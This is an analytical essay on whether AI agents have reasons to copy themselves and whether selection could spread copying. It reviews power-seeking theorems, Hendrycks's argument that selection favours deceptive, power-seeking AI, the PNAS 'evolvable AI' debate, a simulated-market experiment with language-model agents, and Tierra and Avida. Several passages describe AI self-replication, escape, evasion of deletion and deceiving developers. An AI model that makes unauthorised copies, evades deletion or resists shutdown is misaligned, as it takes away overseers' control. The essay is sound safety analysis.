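A replicator copies itself without calculating whether another copy would be useful. The RNA in Spiegelman's test tube doubled as fast with a million molecules as with a thousand, and would have continued until the ingredients ran out. But the agent gains less from each additional copy. If one of its two instances failed, the other would have a reason to replace it, so their number would stay at about two.

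This assumes that the copies know about each other. A copy starts with the same goal and reasons the same way, so if it believes that it is working alone, it will also decide to make a copy, which may make another in turn. An agent that wanted only one backup could then multiply uncontrollably by mistake.

An open-ended goal removes the limit in a different way. Suppose each copy of the chess robot plays games worth 10 a day and costs 2 a day to run. Each new copy then adds 8 a day, however many already exist. The robot would stop copying itself only when something outside it changed, such as the price of computers or the supply of opponents. Even so, it would copy itself only because that was the best available way to get more chess. If somebody sold a cheaper program that played equally well, the robot should buy it instead.

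Freestone, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks this reasoning is backwards. He argues that anything that fails to perpetuate itself tends to disappear, so a paperclip-making machine must put its own survival first and will make paperclips only if that helps it survive. He compares such a machine to the glowing bacteria inside the Hawaiian bobtail squid. Their light helps hide the squid from predators and the squid feeds them sugar, so the glow serves the bacteria's survival, not the other way around.

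But a machine can last for years without giving any priority to its own survival, because people maintain it, as they do a lighthouse. Freestone's argument applies to things whose survival depends on what they do. It is therefore an argument about natural selection, which can spread copying whether or not any agent has a reason for it.

### When a copy is a bad bargain

Small changes to the interrupted task can remove the reason to copy. Suppose the task takes one minute and has a one in ten thousand chance of being interrupted. Even a perfect backup would then add only 0.01 to the expected value, while making it would subtract 2. Making the backup might also take longer than the task, since sending a 140-gigabyte file of weights at one gigabit per second takes about 19 minutes.

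An agent might also be indifferent to interruption by its operators, valuing being stopped by them at 100, the same as finishing. If 8 of the original 10 percentage points came from operators and 2 from crashes, only the crashes would matter to it. A backup against those would add 1.96, slightly less than making it would take away. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at Oxford, describes building competent agents that people can still turn off as a problem more for engineers than for philosophers, though he thinks decision theorists should work on it too. Indifference to interruption would not remove every reason to copy, since a chess robot indifferent to being off might still copy itself so that more games are played.

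Copies can also turn out badly. A copy begins with the same weights, but it will receive different inputs, and somebody may retrain it. If its goal is to win games *itself*, it is a rival from the start. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the copy will work against the original and do damage worth 80. The expected benefit of a loyal copy falls from 9 to 8.1, the expected damage is 8, and making the copy still uses up 2, so the agent would lose 1.9 on average.

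Operators can also punish unauthorised copying by cancelling the whole task whenever they discover a copy. The agent then gains by making one only if the chance of discovery is below about 7 per cent. Permission would remove that risk, so the agent has a reason to ask for it.

A language model that runs on a company's computers usually has easier ways to deal with an interruption than copying itself. The weights stay in storage when an agent stops, so the main loss from an interruption is work in progress. The agent can protect that work by saving its notes and files where the next instance will find them.

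### The power-seeking theorems

Several researchers have tried to prove part of what Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally. Turner and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, modelled an agent that moves among a finite number of states, as a piece moves among the squares of a board. Each state carries a reward, later rewards may count for less than earlier ones, and the agent always follows a best possible plan. They define the power of a state s as

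Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the value of the best plan that starts from s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent already has. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the next step's reward counts compared with the present step's. E is the average over the different rewards the agent might have. A state is therefore powerful if an agent with unknown goals could expect to do well from there.

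A small example shows why such an agent tends to stay on. Suppose it can shut down for good, or stay on and then settle in room A or room B, and it cares only about where it ends up. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three end states in six ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, so staying on is best in the other four. With nine rooms instead of two, staying on is best nine times out of ten. The theorems extend this counting to any pair of states where the futures available from one include those available from the other, if necessary after relabelling.

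In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli extended the result beyond perfect planners to many other decision procedures, provided that changing their settings can redirect them towards different outcomes. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner predicted that, insofar as trained systems optimise the reward that developers used in training, they will tend to seek power for most settings of that reward. They may well not optimise it, since Turner argued in the same year that a trained system need not pursue reward at all.

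The theorems concern options in general, so applying them to copying requires assuming that making a copy leaves the agent every future it had before and adds some new ones. That is plausible if copying uses none of the agent's resources and the agent can delete the copy later. If the agent cannot delete the copy, it has given up every future without that copy. Turner and colleagues also show that the move that leads to more power is not always the one more likely to be best. In their example, a move to a state with power 2/3 is more likely to be best than a move to a state with power 3/4.

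### What the counting leaves out

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) doubts that these theorems support fears of catastrophe. He objects first that they bear mainly on whether an agent would resist shutdown, not on whether it would try to disempower humanity. He then imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent can do nothing except, say, count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most goals favour going there and never leaving, so developers could make an agent safe by telling it about Dreamland. If a clever agent would instead notice that these states are all much alike, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do.

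The same doubt applies to copies. A world with 50 copies of a machine and a world with 51 are different states in a model, but few goals would be much better served by one than the other.

Thorstad also points out that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. If a machine values shutdown above everything else, it will shut down, however many rearrangements of its values would have kept it on. The count is less informative because developers don't pick goals at random. Even when training goes wrong, the resulting goal is still related to the intended one, as it was in the coin game.

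Thorstad also distinguishes three claims: that something would help an agent, that the agent will pursue it, and that the agent will do so to a catastrophic degree. He writes that money would serve many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. A machine could likewise recognise that an unauthorised copy would help and still not make one. Thorstad offers some evidence that moral considerations also restrain language models. He asked GPT-4o, which he grants is far from the best model, whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up cancer research, and it said it would not, giving moral reasons. An answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what an agent would do with real tools. Laboratory tests can examine that more directly.

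### Options and probabilities

Christian Tarsney, also a philosopher, thinks there is some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), he considers an agent that maximises expected utility over a finite series of choices and chance events. He is sceptical that every sufficiently optimised agent must maximise expected utility, but adopts this as a standard assumption. A random process sets the agent's final goals. It favours no outcome in advance and excludes no pattern of preferences, except that the agent will almost certainly care about something.

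Tarsney measures power by the range of *lotteries* an agent can bring about, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. If one position offers every lottery that a second does, plus others, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the first position. If the first position expands the range in every direction, the agent will choose it with probability 1. Survival usually increases an agent's power, because a destroyed agent can bring about only one lottery, and a surviving agent could roughly match that lottery by doing nothing.

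A free and obedient copy qualifies too. In the interrupted task, a lone agent can produce any chance of success from 0 to 90 per cent, depending on how often it chooses to work. The copy raises the upper limit to 99 per cent. But if the copy costs money, the agent loses every outcome in which it keeps that money, so neither range of possible outcomes contains the other. Tarsney accepts that most real choices involve trade-offs like this. He proves that no measure of power that random agents would generally favour can rank all their options, so the theory often makes no prediction. He expects it to predict more about agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power.

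Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* is more sceptical. Tarsney reports that Gallow finds some goals useful to many kinds of agents but does not count power-seeking among them. Gallow warns that if power means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, it is useful by definition, and therefore uninteresting. The same objection applies to a copy that takes no resources to make and always obeys. Gallow does find that very intelligent agents may favour choices that keep their options open, but Thorstad notes that this is not the same as tending to maximise the chance of keeping them.

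That distinction determines whether the formal results support making backup copies. An agent with a 90 per cent chance of finishing its task already has the option of finishing. A backup raises the chance of success without adding an option, so a preference for keeping options open gives the agent little reason to make one. On Tarsney's measure, a 99 per cent chance of success counts as something new that the agent can bring about. His measure seems better here, since an agent that wants to finish its task would obviously have reason to prefer 99 per cent to 90. But we can infer that preference from the agent's goal and the two probabilities, so the theorem adds little unless we know nothing about the agent's goals.

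### What a machine would need

A machine without drives would have a reason to copy itself if copies could advance one of its goals and the expected gain outweighed the resources needed to run them, the risk that they would go wrong and any penalty for making them. There would also have to be no better way to advance the goal, such as saving notes, using a different program or making a request to its operators. Even then, another goal, such as obeying the rules, might take priority.

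An agent that worked for weeks on a valuable task, on unreliable computers and with plenty of cheap processing power available, could meet all these conditions. If the task had a definite end, the agent would usually have no reason to make more than a few copies. If its goal were open-ended and every extra copy helped, it could keep copying itself for as long as it could find computers.

The people who run the machine control much of this. If operators restart an interrupted agent successfully nine times out of ten, its chance of failing is already down to 1 per cent. A copy would then be worth only 0.9, less than the 2 the agent would give up to make it, so the agent would not make any.

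## How selection could spread copying without any wish for it

A second reply to the claim that machines have no reason to reproduce is that selection could spread copying even if no machine works out, as the chess robot does, that a copy would be worth having. If AI systems differ from one another, new ones resemble the ones they came from, and some kinds leave more copies than others, then the kinds that leave the most copies will become common. This will happen whatever the systems want, even if, like the smallpox virus, they want nothing.

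### How fast a small advantage spreads

Suppose that 1,001 AI agents are running on a network. A thousand are of an ordinary type that leaves one copy each per generation, so their number stays the same. The last one is a variant whose type leaves 10 per cent more, or 1.1 copies each on average. It might answer a little faster, so that people start it more often, or it might be slightly harder to uninstall. After t generations there are 1.1^t copies of the variant, and it draws level with the others when

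1.1^t = 1,000, so t = ln 1,000 / ln 1.1 ≈ 72.5

It therefore overtakes them in the 73rd generation.

| Generation | Copies of the variant | Share of all agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 24 | 10 | 1% |
| 48 | 97 | 9% |
| 73 | 1,051 | 51% |
| 97 | about 10,350 | 91% |

For most of that time the variant would be easy to overlook. If the network had room for only 1,001 agents, there would be fewer of each type, but each type's share would be the same as without the limit.

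With an advantage of 1 per cent, a type would take about 695 generations to spread as far, and a type that doubled every generation would need only ten. How long this takes depends on what counts as a generation. 73 generations would take 73 years if each one is a new yearly product, but about three days if agents copy themselves every hour.

These figures are averages, and a single copy can easily do worse by chance. If the number of copies each agent leaves follows a Poisson distribution, as simple models of mutation assume, a lone variant with a 10 per cent advantage dies out about 82 per cent of the time. The variant becomes more likely to spread once it has survived its first few generations or arisen several times.

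People can also delete copies. If they remove a fraction d of the variant's copies in each generation, each copy leaves 1.1 × (1 − d) on average, so the variant declines when d is more than about 9.1 per cent. Deleting 5 per cent only delays the point at which the variant draws level, to about the 157th generation, while deleting 10 per cent makes it shrink by 1 per cent a generation. People have to target the variant specifically, because deleting a tenth of all agents would leave the proportions unchanged.

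But deletion favours copies that can escape it. Suppose people catch and delete 20 per cent of the variant's copies, enough to make it die out. If a mutated form escapes three out of five of those deletions, it loses only 8 per cent of its copies. Each copy then leaves 1.012 copies on average, and the mutated form begins to spread. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry illustrates the danger with the sorcerer's apprentice, who splits an enchanted broom with an axe and ends up with two. Boudry adds that under natural selection, the brooms best at avoiding destruction would be the ones to multiply.

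The calculation does not depend on what the variant wants. Nobody in the debate disputes the calculation, but people disagree about whether it will ever apply to AI systems.

### From competition to selfish machines

Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, thinks that they will. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues as follows:

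1. Companies and armed forces compete, and those that hand more decisions to AI agents will outdo those that hold back.
2. Users will adapt agents to different jobs and give them different restrictions, so the agents will vary.
3. Developers will base new agents on earlier ones, so traits will persist.
4. People will adopt and copy some agents more than others.
5. Agents with weaker restrictions will tend to do better, because they have more options.
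6. Deceptive and power-seeking agents will therefore become common, and people will gradually lose control of them, including control over how the next generation turns out.

Steps 2 to 4 are Lewontin's three conditions. Hendrycks interprets heredity broadly, to include one agent imitating another or engineers reusing the same training data. In his example, Google's Chrome browser won users from Microsoft's Internet Explorer, which had become slow and unreliable, and Microsoft then built its next browser on the same underlying technology as Chrome. Much of Chrome's design thus spread into a rival product without any browser wishing for it.

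He illustrates the first step with a company whose staff check everything an AI agent does. After months of finding nothing to correct, they stop. They then replace their detailed instructions with broad ones, such as to run a marketing campaign like the last one, and give the agent a bank account and the power to hire and fire. A competitor that insisted on checking would be slower and more expensive.

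The argument depends most on its fifth step. Hendrycks compares an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught. The second may seldom break the law, but it can do so when that would be profitable. Customers won't necessarily prefer the second agent, though, because a company is liable for what its agents do, and most employers would not knowingly hire an accountant who obeyed the law only when watched. Hendrycks allows for this when he describes agents that risk getting caught if the fines are smaller than the profits. His conclusion therefore depends on how well governments enforce the law, which varies widely between industries and countries.

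Hendrycks uses "selfish" broadly, for behaviour that spreads an individual's own information at the expense of others, with or without intention. A male lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense, because their mother is then ready to mate with him sooner. Hendrycks also writes that an AI that automates a task and leaves somebody jobless is often behaving selfishly, a standard that would also make the power loom selfish. Selection among products will surely favour machines that do people's jobs more cheaply, but this gives little reason to expect machines that lie to their owners or refuse to be turned off.

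Hendrycks expects AI to evolve quickly, perhaps through millions or billions of generations in a human lifetime. That pace is possible for agents that differ only in their instructions or in a small piece of software, which a program can change in seconds, but it is much less plausible for new models, since training a large one takes months. Hendrycks does not think the outcome is inevitable, and recommends careful design of agents' motivations, restrictions on what they can do, and institutions that reward cooperation.

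### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions, but argue that this settles very little because populations can meet them to very different degrees. They use Godfrey-Smith's framework, which places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space" whose dimensions are the features that make a case more or less typical of Darwinian evolution. These include how accurately offspring inherit traits, how far success depends on an individual's own characteristics rather than chance, and whether small changes in design usually make small differences to success.

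The finches of Daphne Major are a typical case of natural selection. Boudry and Friederich consider most computer viruses a marginal case, because the viruses reproduce at different rates but don't mutate, so selection has no new variants to act on. They expect AI development to be atypical too. Finches inherit only from their parents, and their beaks change in small steps. AI companies borrow ideas from competitors, which tangles the lines of descent, and their engineers can throw out a design and start again.

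Boudry and Friederich put the most weight on whether anybody directs the process. Engineers partly understand what they are building and can predict some effects of a change, so they don't have to wait for a lucky accident. They also choose which versions to keep. Boudry and Friederich think this choice matters more, because an intelligent selector could determine the outcome even if all the variation were random.

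### Breeding and blind selection

Lewontin's conditions apply equally to a drought that kills small-beaked finches and a breeder who kills them on purpose. Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with breeders. He then described "unconscious selection", in which people keep their favourite animals without meaning to alter the breed, and used it to move from deliberate breeding to selection in nature.

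According to Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks explains in an appendix that he ignores the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. They agree that the difference doesn't affect whether a population evolves, but they think it is crucial to what evolves. They also think Hendrycks uses a broad definition of selection, covering both kinds, to argue that selection will act on AI, and a narrower one, covering only blind selection, to predict that AI will be selfish.

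Dogs are their main example. People have bred many kinds of dog to be meek and obedient, and have often killed dogs that attacked people or kept those dogs from breeding. Lewontin's conditions all hold, yet the result is the opposite of a ruthless animal. In the calculation, a breeder decides how many copies each type leaves, and she can set that number at zero for a variant she dislikes.

Boudry and Friederich don't claim that this makes AI safe. Breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. Those systems would still be domesticated in Boudry and Friederich's sense, because humans would control how they reproduce.

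Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, dispute the common assumption that domestic species are those under human control, because such species have arisen from a wider variety of relationships with people. In one widely held account of the first dogs, for instance, wolves that were less afraid of people fed on scraps near human camps, and their descendants grew tamer long before anyone bred them deliberately. If that is right, selection can favour tameness without a breeder, as long as animals get their food by tolerating people. AI systems that had escaped human control might also evolve towards tameness for as long as their spread depended on people's goodwill.

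### Deceiving the breeder

Boudry and Friederich consider an AI agent that understands how developers choose which systems to keep and hides its selfish aims in order to be chosen. They object that such an agent must already be selfish, so its deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. For natural selection to be responsible, the selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the developers noticing and selecting against it, and the two authors have seen no convincing reason to expect that.

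The charge of circularity is fair against anyone who relies on natural selection alone. But an agent's first unwanted goal could come from its training, as in the coin game, without any competition among agents. Boudry and Friederich recognise that deceptive AI might cause a catastrophe in such ways, but they set these cases aside because they aren't Darwinian.

Deception can also evolve without any intent to deceive, as the markings on Boudry's moth did. A more relevant case is barnyard grass, a weed that farmers in Asia changed by accident. For centuries they weeded their rice fields by hand, pulling up the grass wherever they recognised it. The first of these weeds had no selfish plan to hide, but the plants that looked most like rice survived to set seed, and one form of the weed now closely resembles a young rice plant.

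Developers who discard every model they catch misbehaving could have a similar effect. They will keep models that behave well, and any that misbehave only in situations the tests don't cover. Hendrycks lists merely appearing useful among the traits that might help an AI spread. The comparison with weeds is imperfect, because farmers never controlled how barnyard grass reproduced, whereas developers decide which model to release. Developers can also improve their tests, though like the farmers they can still remove only what they recognise.

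### How blind is a market?

Even if people choose every AI system that gets copied, pressure from competitors may keep them from getting what they want. Boudry and Friederich answer this worry with the examples of aviation and nuclear power. Flying has become much safer over decades of fierce competition between airlines, partly because passengers avoid airlines they think are dangerous. After terrorists bombed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, the security failures that came to light led to expensive settlements and helped bankrupt the company. Nuclear power now causes very few deaths for the energy it produces, even counting accidents, although critics once predicted that competition for cheap reactors would erode safety. Boudry and Friederich conclude that competition makes a technology safer when customers, regulators and courts penalise danger.

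Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI differs from both. Regulators of nuclear power can concentrate on known failures, such as a loss of coolant, but nobody can list all the ways a general-purpose AI might do harm. Engineers also understand reactors much better than neural networks. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders knew nothing about genes for most of history and sometimes made mistakes, such as producing poisonous varieties of potato. They think such ignorance makes AI harder to control but does not create selection for selfishness.

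Both examples are favourable, however. A plane crash is public within hours and damages the airline's reputation, and its victims are the airline's own customers. Markets do much worse when buyers can't see a fault or other people bear the harm. Oil companies sold leaded petrol for decades, and drivers had little reason to stop buying it, since it ran well in their cars and the lead went into everybody's air.

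An experiment from October 2026 shows how a market can select for a fault that nobody wanted. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up populations of 20 agents, all running on the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same arithmetic problem, which involved multiplying five-digit numbers. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

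In one market, the researchers fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. In the other, wrong answers carried no fine, but each token an agent produced cost it one unit. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers' program picked one of the five most profitable survivors, and a language model wrote a varied version of that survivor's prompt for a replacement agent. In either market, an agent with average starting performance lost a little over 200 units a round and would have gone bankrupt in about five rounds.

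The researchers ran each market ten times. Where wrong answers cost money, average accuracy rose from 37 per cent to 94 per cent. Where tokens cost money, token use fell by about half, from 309 to 160, and accuracy fell from 37 per cent to 10 per cent. The token market didn't reward wrong answers, but the model does arithmetic better when it writes out its working, so prompts that led to short answers also led to wrong ones. In eight of the ten runs of the token market, all the agents left at the end were descended from a single founder.

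Rewriting the prompts might have changed the agents' behaviour even without selection, so Pilgrim and colleagues ran a third condition in which their program removed and copied agents at random. Accuracy rose to 67 per cent in that condition, although with only ten runs this could have been chance. Some of the improvement in the first market may therefore have come from the rewriting, but rewriting can't explain the collapse in the second, where accuracy moved in the opposite direction.

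The agents had no memory from one round to the next. Nobody told them that they were in a market, how it paid, or that they could go bankrupt, so they could not have been trying to survive. This is a very clear case of copying that spreads traits without any wish to spread. Darwin's term "unconscious selection" describes it quite well, because the researchers designed the market's rules but none of them chose inaccurate agents.

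Getting sums wrong is very different from seeking power, though, and real customers would soon stop paying for arithmetic that was wrong nine times out of ten. The experiment is better evidence about qualities that customers can't easily check. If such a quality is correlated with something they pay for, competition may change it without anyone intending it to.

### Machines that design their successors

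Boudry and Friederich don't think selection would be blind even if future AI systems took over their own development. A system that understood itself could plan its improvements according to explicit criteria, as a breeder does but with far more knowledge. They ask why a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than humans, would submit to a process as clumsy as natural selection. They think intelligence has already reduced the role of natural selection. Humans and their livestock make up over 96 per cent of the total weight of mammals on Earth, and people now control much of their own reproduction and nearly all of their animals'.

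Hendrycks argues that once AI systems develop new AI systems, the ones least constrained by their original programmers will improve fastest and drift furthest from what those programmers intended.

Much depends on how many systems are doing the planning. A single AI that decided which others could run would be a breeder, and what evolved would depend on its preferences. But if a thousand AI systems each designed their own successors, none of them would control which line of descent ran on most of the computers, just as no company controls the market by planning its own products. If one line designs successors that leave one copy each and another designs successors that leave 1.1 on average, the second will overtake the first, just as it would if its advantage had come from a random mutation. As Boudry and Friederich themselves point out, Lewontin's conditions don't specify where variation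 comes from.

Planners, unlike finches, could agree on limits and enforce them. They might find this easier than humans do if they could inspect each other's code. Without such an agreement, each system's foresight would not prevent selection among them. Whether to call the result natural selection is partly a question of definition. Boudry and Friederich allow that AI might outcompete humanity in a way that isn't blind.

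### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 three scientists took up the argument in *Evolvable AI*, an article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*). Viktor Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Luc Steels founded an AI laboratory in Brussels, and Eörs Szathmáry co-wrote *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, an influential book on events such as the origin of cells. Their abstract, which The Living Library reprints, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution.

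Müller and his co-authors distinguish a *breeder scenario*, in which humans decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce, from an *ecosystem scenario*, in which systems in an open environment are selected by how well they spread, without human control. Boudry welcomes this distinction, which is close to the one between domesticated and feral. But Müller and his co-authors are more worried than he is. They argue that evolving AI could become dangerous well before it reached human-level intelligence. Biology offers plenty of support for this, since viruses can be dangerous without any intelligence.

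AI could also evolve in ways that animals can't. A finch that strengthened its beak through exercise would not hatch chicks with stronger beaks, but an AI system can pass on what it has learned. It could improve its successors by design instead of relying on useful mutations, as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary notes in its summary of the article. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, the article suggests that a language model could work out which abilities it needed to replicate, then find suitable code and add it to itself. Bacteria similarly pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from unrelated bacteria.

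Boudry and Friederich treat borrowing and deliberate design as reasons to think that AI evolution is less Darwinian. Both sides can be right, because borrowing can make evolution less Darwinian and still help a trait spread. Bacteria that exchange genes are less typical of Darwinian evolution than finches are, but the exchange has made antibiotic resistance spread faster.

Human control of breeding does not completely reassure Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026). In *Reply to Boudry*, they explain that as AI systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by their outward behaviour, which biologists call the phenotype. Such testing can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure. If a model fails dangerously in one task out of every 100,000, a thousand tests have only about a 1 per cent chance of catching the problem, but customers who give the model a million tasks should expect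 about ten failures.

They add that there is a trade-off between how useful an agent is and how easy it is to control. An agent that asks for permission at every step is easy to control but saves its owner little work. Developers who select for intelligence and independence may therefore end up with systems that are harder to supervise, even if they never selected for disobedience.

Their main proposal is to keep the reproduction of AI systems under centralised human control, which the Hungarian summary says must be "absolute and complete". It is too late to do this for models whose weights companies have already published, but such a rule could still cover future models, or the large computers needed to run the most capable ones.

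### The dispute in *PNAS*

Boudry responded in July 2026 with *Domesticated, Not Feral*, a letter to the journal. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be very dangerous, but thought the three scientists had overstated how close it was. They had asked whether the world was approaching a "Wuhan moment" for AI. Boudry thought this comparison failed because the virus that causes Covid-19 came from a lineage that wild selection had shaped for hundreds of millions of years, while AI systems have always been domesticated.

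The authors replied that they had meant a different point, which was that people had known before the pandemic how new diseases pass from animals to humans, and stricter regulation could have made this less likely. They also described how a domesticated AI system could become wild. A system that deceived people could gain leverage over them, and might use it to acquire the ability to replicate with inherited variation. Evolution could then begin after the first escape, even if it had not caused that escape. They cited laboratory tests in which language models had copied themselves as evidence that the threat is near, but acknowledged that this copying was not yet a result of evolution.

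So neither side claims that AI systems are evolving in the wild today. They disagree about how reassuring this is. Boudry is right that present systems have no history of wild selection, but domestication can end abruptly. American mink escaped from European fur farms within decades of their arrival, and their descendants now breed across much of the continent.

An AI that escapes may keep some of the traits people bred into it. A reader commenting on one of Boudry's essays pointed out that feral dogs keep many of the traits that people bred into their ancestors, and suggested that a feral AI would likewise start out docile. How long it stayed docile would depend on how fast it reproduced and how much its copies varied. Exact copies of a model's weights don't vary, so a population of them could grow without evolving. But the experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues shows that selection can change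 agents a great deal when only their prompts differ, and an escaped agent could presumably rewrite its own prompt.

The two sides also disagree about how to act when the odds are unknown. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Since some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, the three want governments to plan for the worst outcome experts consider possible. Boudry objects that the principle leaves out the harm of going without a technology. Denmark and other countries suspended AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine for fear of blood clots, he writes, although Covid caused far more clots. He accepts that a catastrophic and irreversible risk might be an exception, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The principle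 therefore matters mostly for more expensive measures, such as central control of all copying.

Boudry responds to concerns about the limits of testing by repeating that breeders selected dogs by their outward traits for thousands of years without understanding what went on inside them. This answer is weaker than it seems, because a company that misjudges a model may be running many thousands of identical copies, all of which will fail in the same circumstances. A breeder who misjudges a puppy has one dangerous dog, and its litter-mates will all be somewhat different.

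He also finds some hope in biology, writing that parasites almost never wipe out their hosts, viruses often become less deadly, and arms races rarely end in permanent victory for one side. He expects that people will need docile AI systems to hunt down feral ones. There are exceptions to the claim about parasites. One fungus has driven dozens of amphibian species to extinction, because it infects many species and survives the loss of any one of them. Selection makes a parasite milder only if its spread depends on keeping the host alive. A feral AI would depend on working computers and electricity, and so, at present, on the people who maintain them.

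### Measuring control

Humans can have more or less control over copying. An engineer may start each copy of an agent by hand, write software that starts more copies when demand rises, or let an agent start its own helpers and write their instructions. Somewhere along this range human control becomes mostly nominal, and the terms "breeder" and "domesticated" don't identify where.

Rana and Singh (2026) made a similar complaint in another letter to *PNAS*, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*. They find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings useful, but think regulators can't act on it until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would examine both the model's own abilities and the whole system around it.

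The calculation about the variant suggests one such measure, the average number of surviving copies that each agent leaves after people have deleted those they found. Epidemiologists use an equivalent measure for infectious diseases, where an outbreak grows if each case leads on average to more than one new case, and otherwise fades. A company can work out the number for agents on its own computers, because it has records of every copy that starts and stops. Nobody keeps such records for models that people have downloaded, and even if someone did, the records would miss an agent that had spread by avoiding detection.

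## Experiments with self-copying programs

Nobody claims that AI systems are evolving in the wild, but for decades researchers have watched much simpler programs evolve inside closed computer systems. These programs are often only a few dozen instructions long, and nothing in them could plausibly count as a feeling or a plan. The experiments show what evolves once programs can copy themselves, and whether copying can begin without anyone programming it.

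### Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), by the biologist Thomas Ray, describes a system called Tierra, which Ray started with a single 80-instruction program he had written himself. The program found its own beginning and end, reserved a block of memory of the same length, copied itself there one instruction at a time and then started the copy. Ray had written the program to debug the system and gave it no abilities beyond copying itself.

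The programs shared a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. A routine Ray called the slicer gave each program short turns on the processor. Once the memory was about 80 per cent full, another, the reaper, began deleting programs. It generally deleted the oldest first, but a program moved up the queue when it made errors. Ray told the University of Delaware magazine Messenger that without the reaper "the creatures would live forever" and leave no room for new ones. He also made the system flip a random bit about once in every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so between 3 and 8 per cent of the ancestor's copies contained a copying error. Ray thus supplied two of Lewontin's conditions, variation and heredity, and differences in fitness followed from the shortage of processor time and memory.

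The ancestor marked important places in its code with patterns of two do-nothing instructions, written here as 0 and 1. The pattern 1100 marked the start of its copying routine, and 1110 marked the end of the program. A single flipped bit could turn 1100 into 1110. A program with this mutation measured itself as 45 instructions long and produced a copy of that length, which had no copying routine.

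A short copy that lacked the copying routine could not reproduce on its own. But Tierra let programs run one another's code, though not overwrite it. When the short program called for a copying routine, the system searched nearby memory, found a neighbour's routine and ran that. The short program multiplied, and because it had less code to copy, it outcompeted the programs it depended on. Ray called such programs parasites. They typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run, which his laptop could execute in well under an hour.

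Resistance evolved next. When Ray placed a parasite between two resistant programs, each 79 instructions long, the parasite soon died out, whereas it persisted indefinitely alongside the ancestor. A parasite of 51 instructions later overcame this resistance. In other programs, the copying routine changed so that it never returned control to a parasite that called it. Instead, it used the parasite's processor time to make more copies of its own program. These "hyper-parasites" drove the parasites to extinction.

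The 45-instruction parasite came from one flipped bit in a program that could not represent its neighbours, let alone exploit them on purpose. Words such as "parasite" and "resistance" can mislead here because they suggest strategy. The parasite's call to a copying routine had a reproductive function but no motive, like the brooding of James's hen on her first nest.

### Avida

Avida is a later system of the same kind, in which programs can gain processing time by performing logic operations. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues started each population with 3,600 identical copies of a hand-written program. Of its 50 instructions, 15 handled copying and the other 35 did nothing, which left room for new functions to evolve.

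The researchers rewarded nine logical operations, none of which the ancestor could perform. Performing the simplest doubled a program's processing speed, and performing the hardest, called EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two 32-digit strings of ones and zeros and outputs a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. The shortest program the researchers could write for it was 19 instructions long.

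EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations, in runs that lasted about 16,000 of the ancestor's generations. When the researchers withheld the reward for one or two of the simpler operations, it still evolved in 124 of 360 populations. But when they rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of 50, even though those populations produced more different programs on average. The simpler operations had helped EQU evolve because they brought an immediate advantage and left code that EQU could use.

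In the population that Lenski and colleagues traced step by step, the last mutation before EQU appeared cut fitness by more than half. EQU stopped working when the researchers reversed that mutation. An agent that wanted the largest reward could have worked towards it from the start, and might have accepted this loss for the sake of the next step. Selection has no foresight, so the next step came by luck, since only two programs ever had that harmful combination of mutations.

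In Avida, a program that gave a correct output ran faster and so finished copying itself sooner. The programs did not learn from this reward. Lenski and colleagues decided which operations to reward, much as a breeder would, but they did not choose which programs to copy, so Avida falls between the breeder and ecosystem scenarios.

### Copying that nobody wrote

Tierra and Avida both began with a program that could already copy itself, whereas *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) began with random bytes. Its "soup" usually held 131,072 programs, each 64 bytes long, in a tiny programming language called BFF. Only ten of the 256 possible bytes are BFF instructions, and most of the others do nothing.

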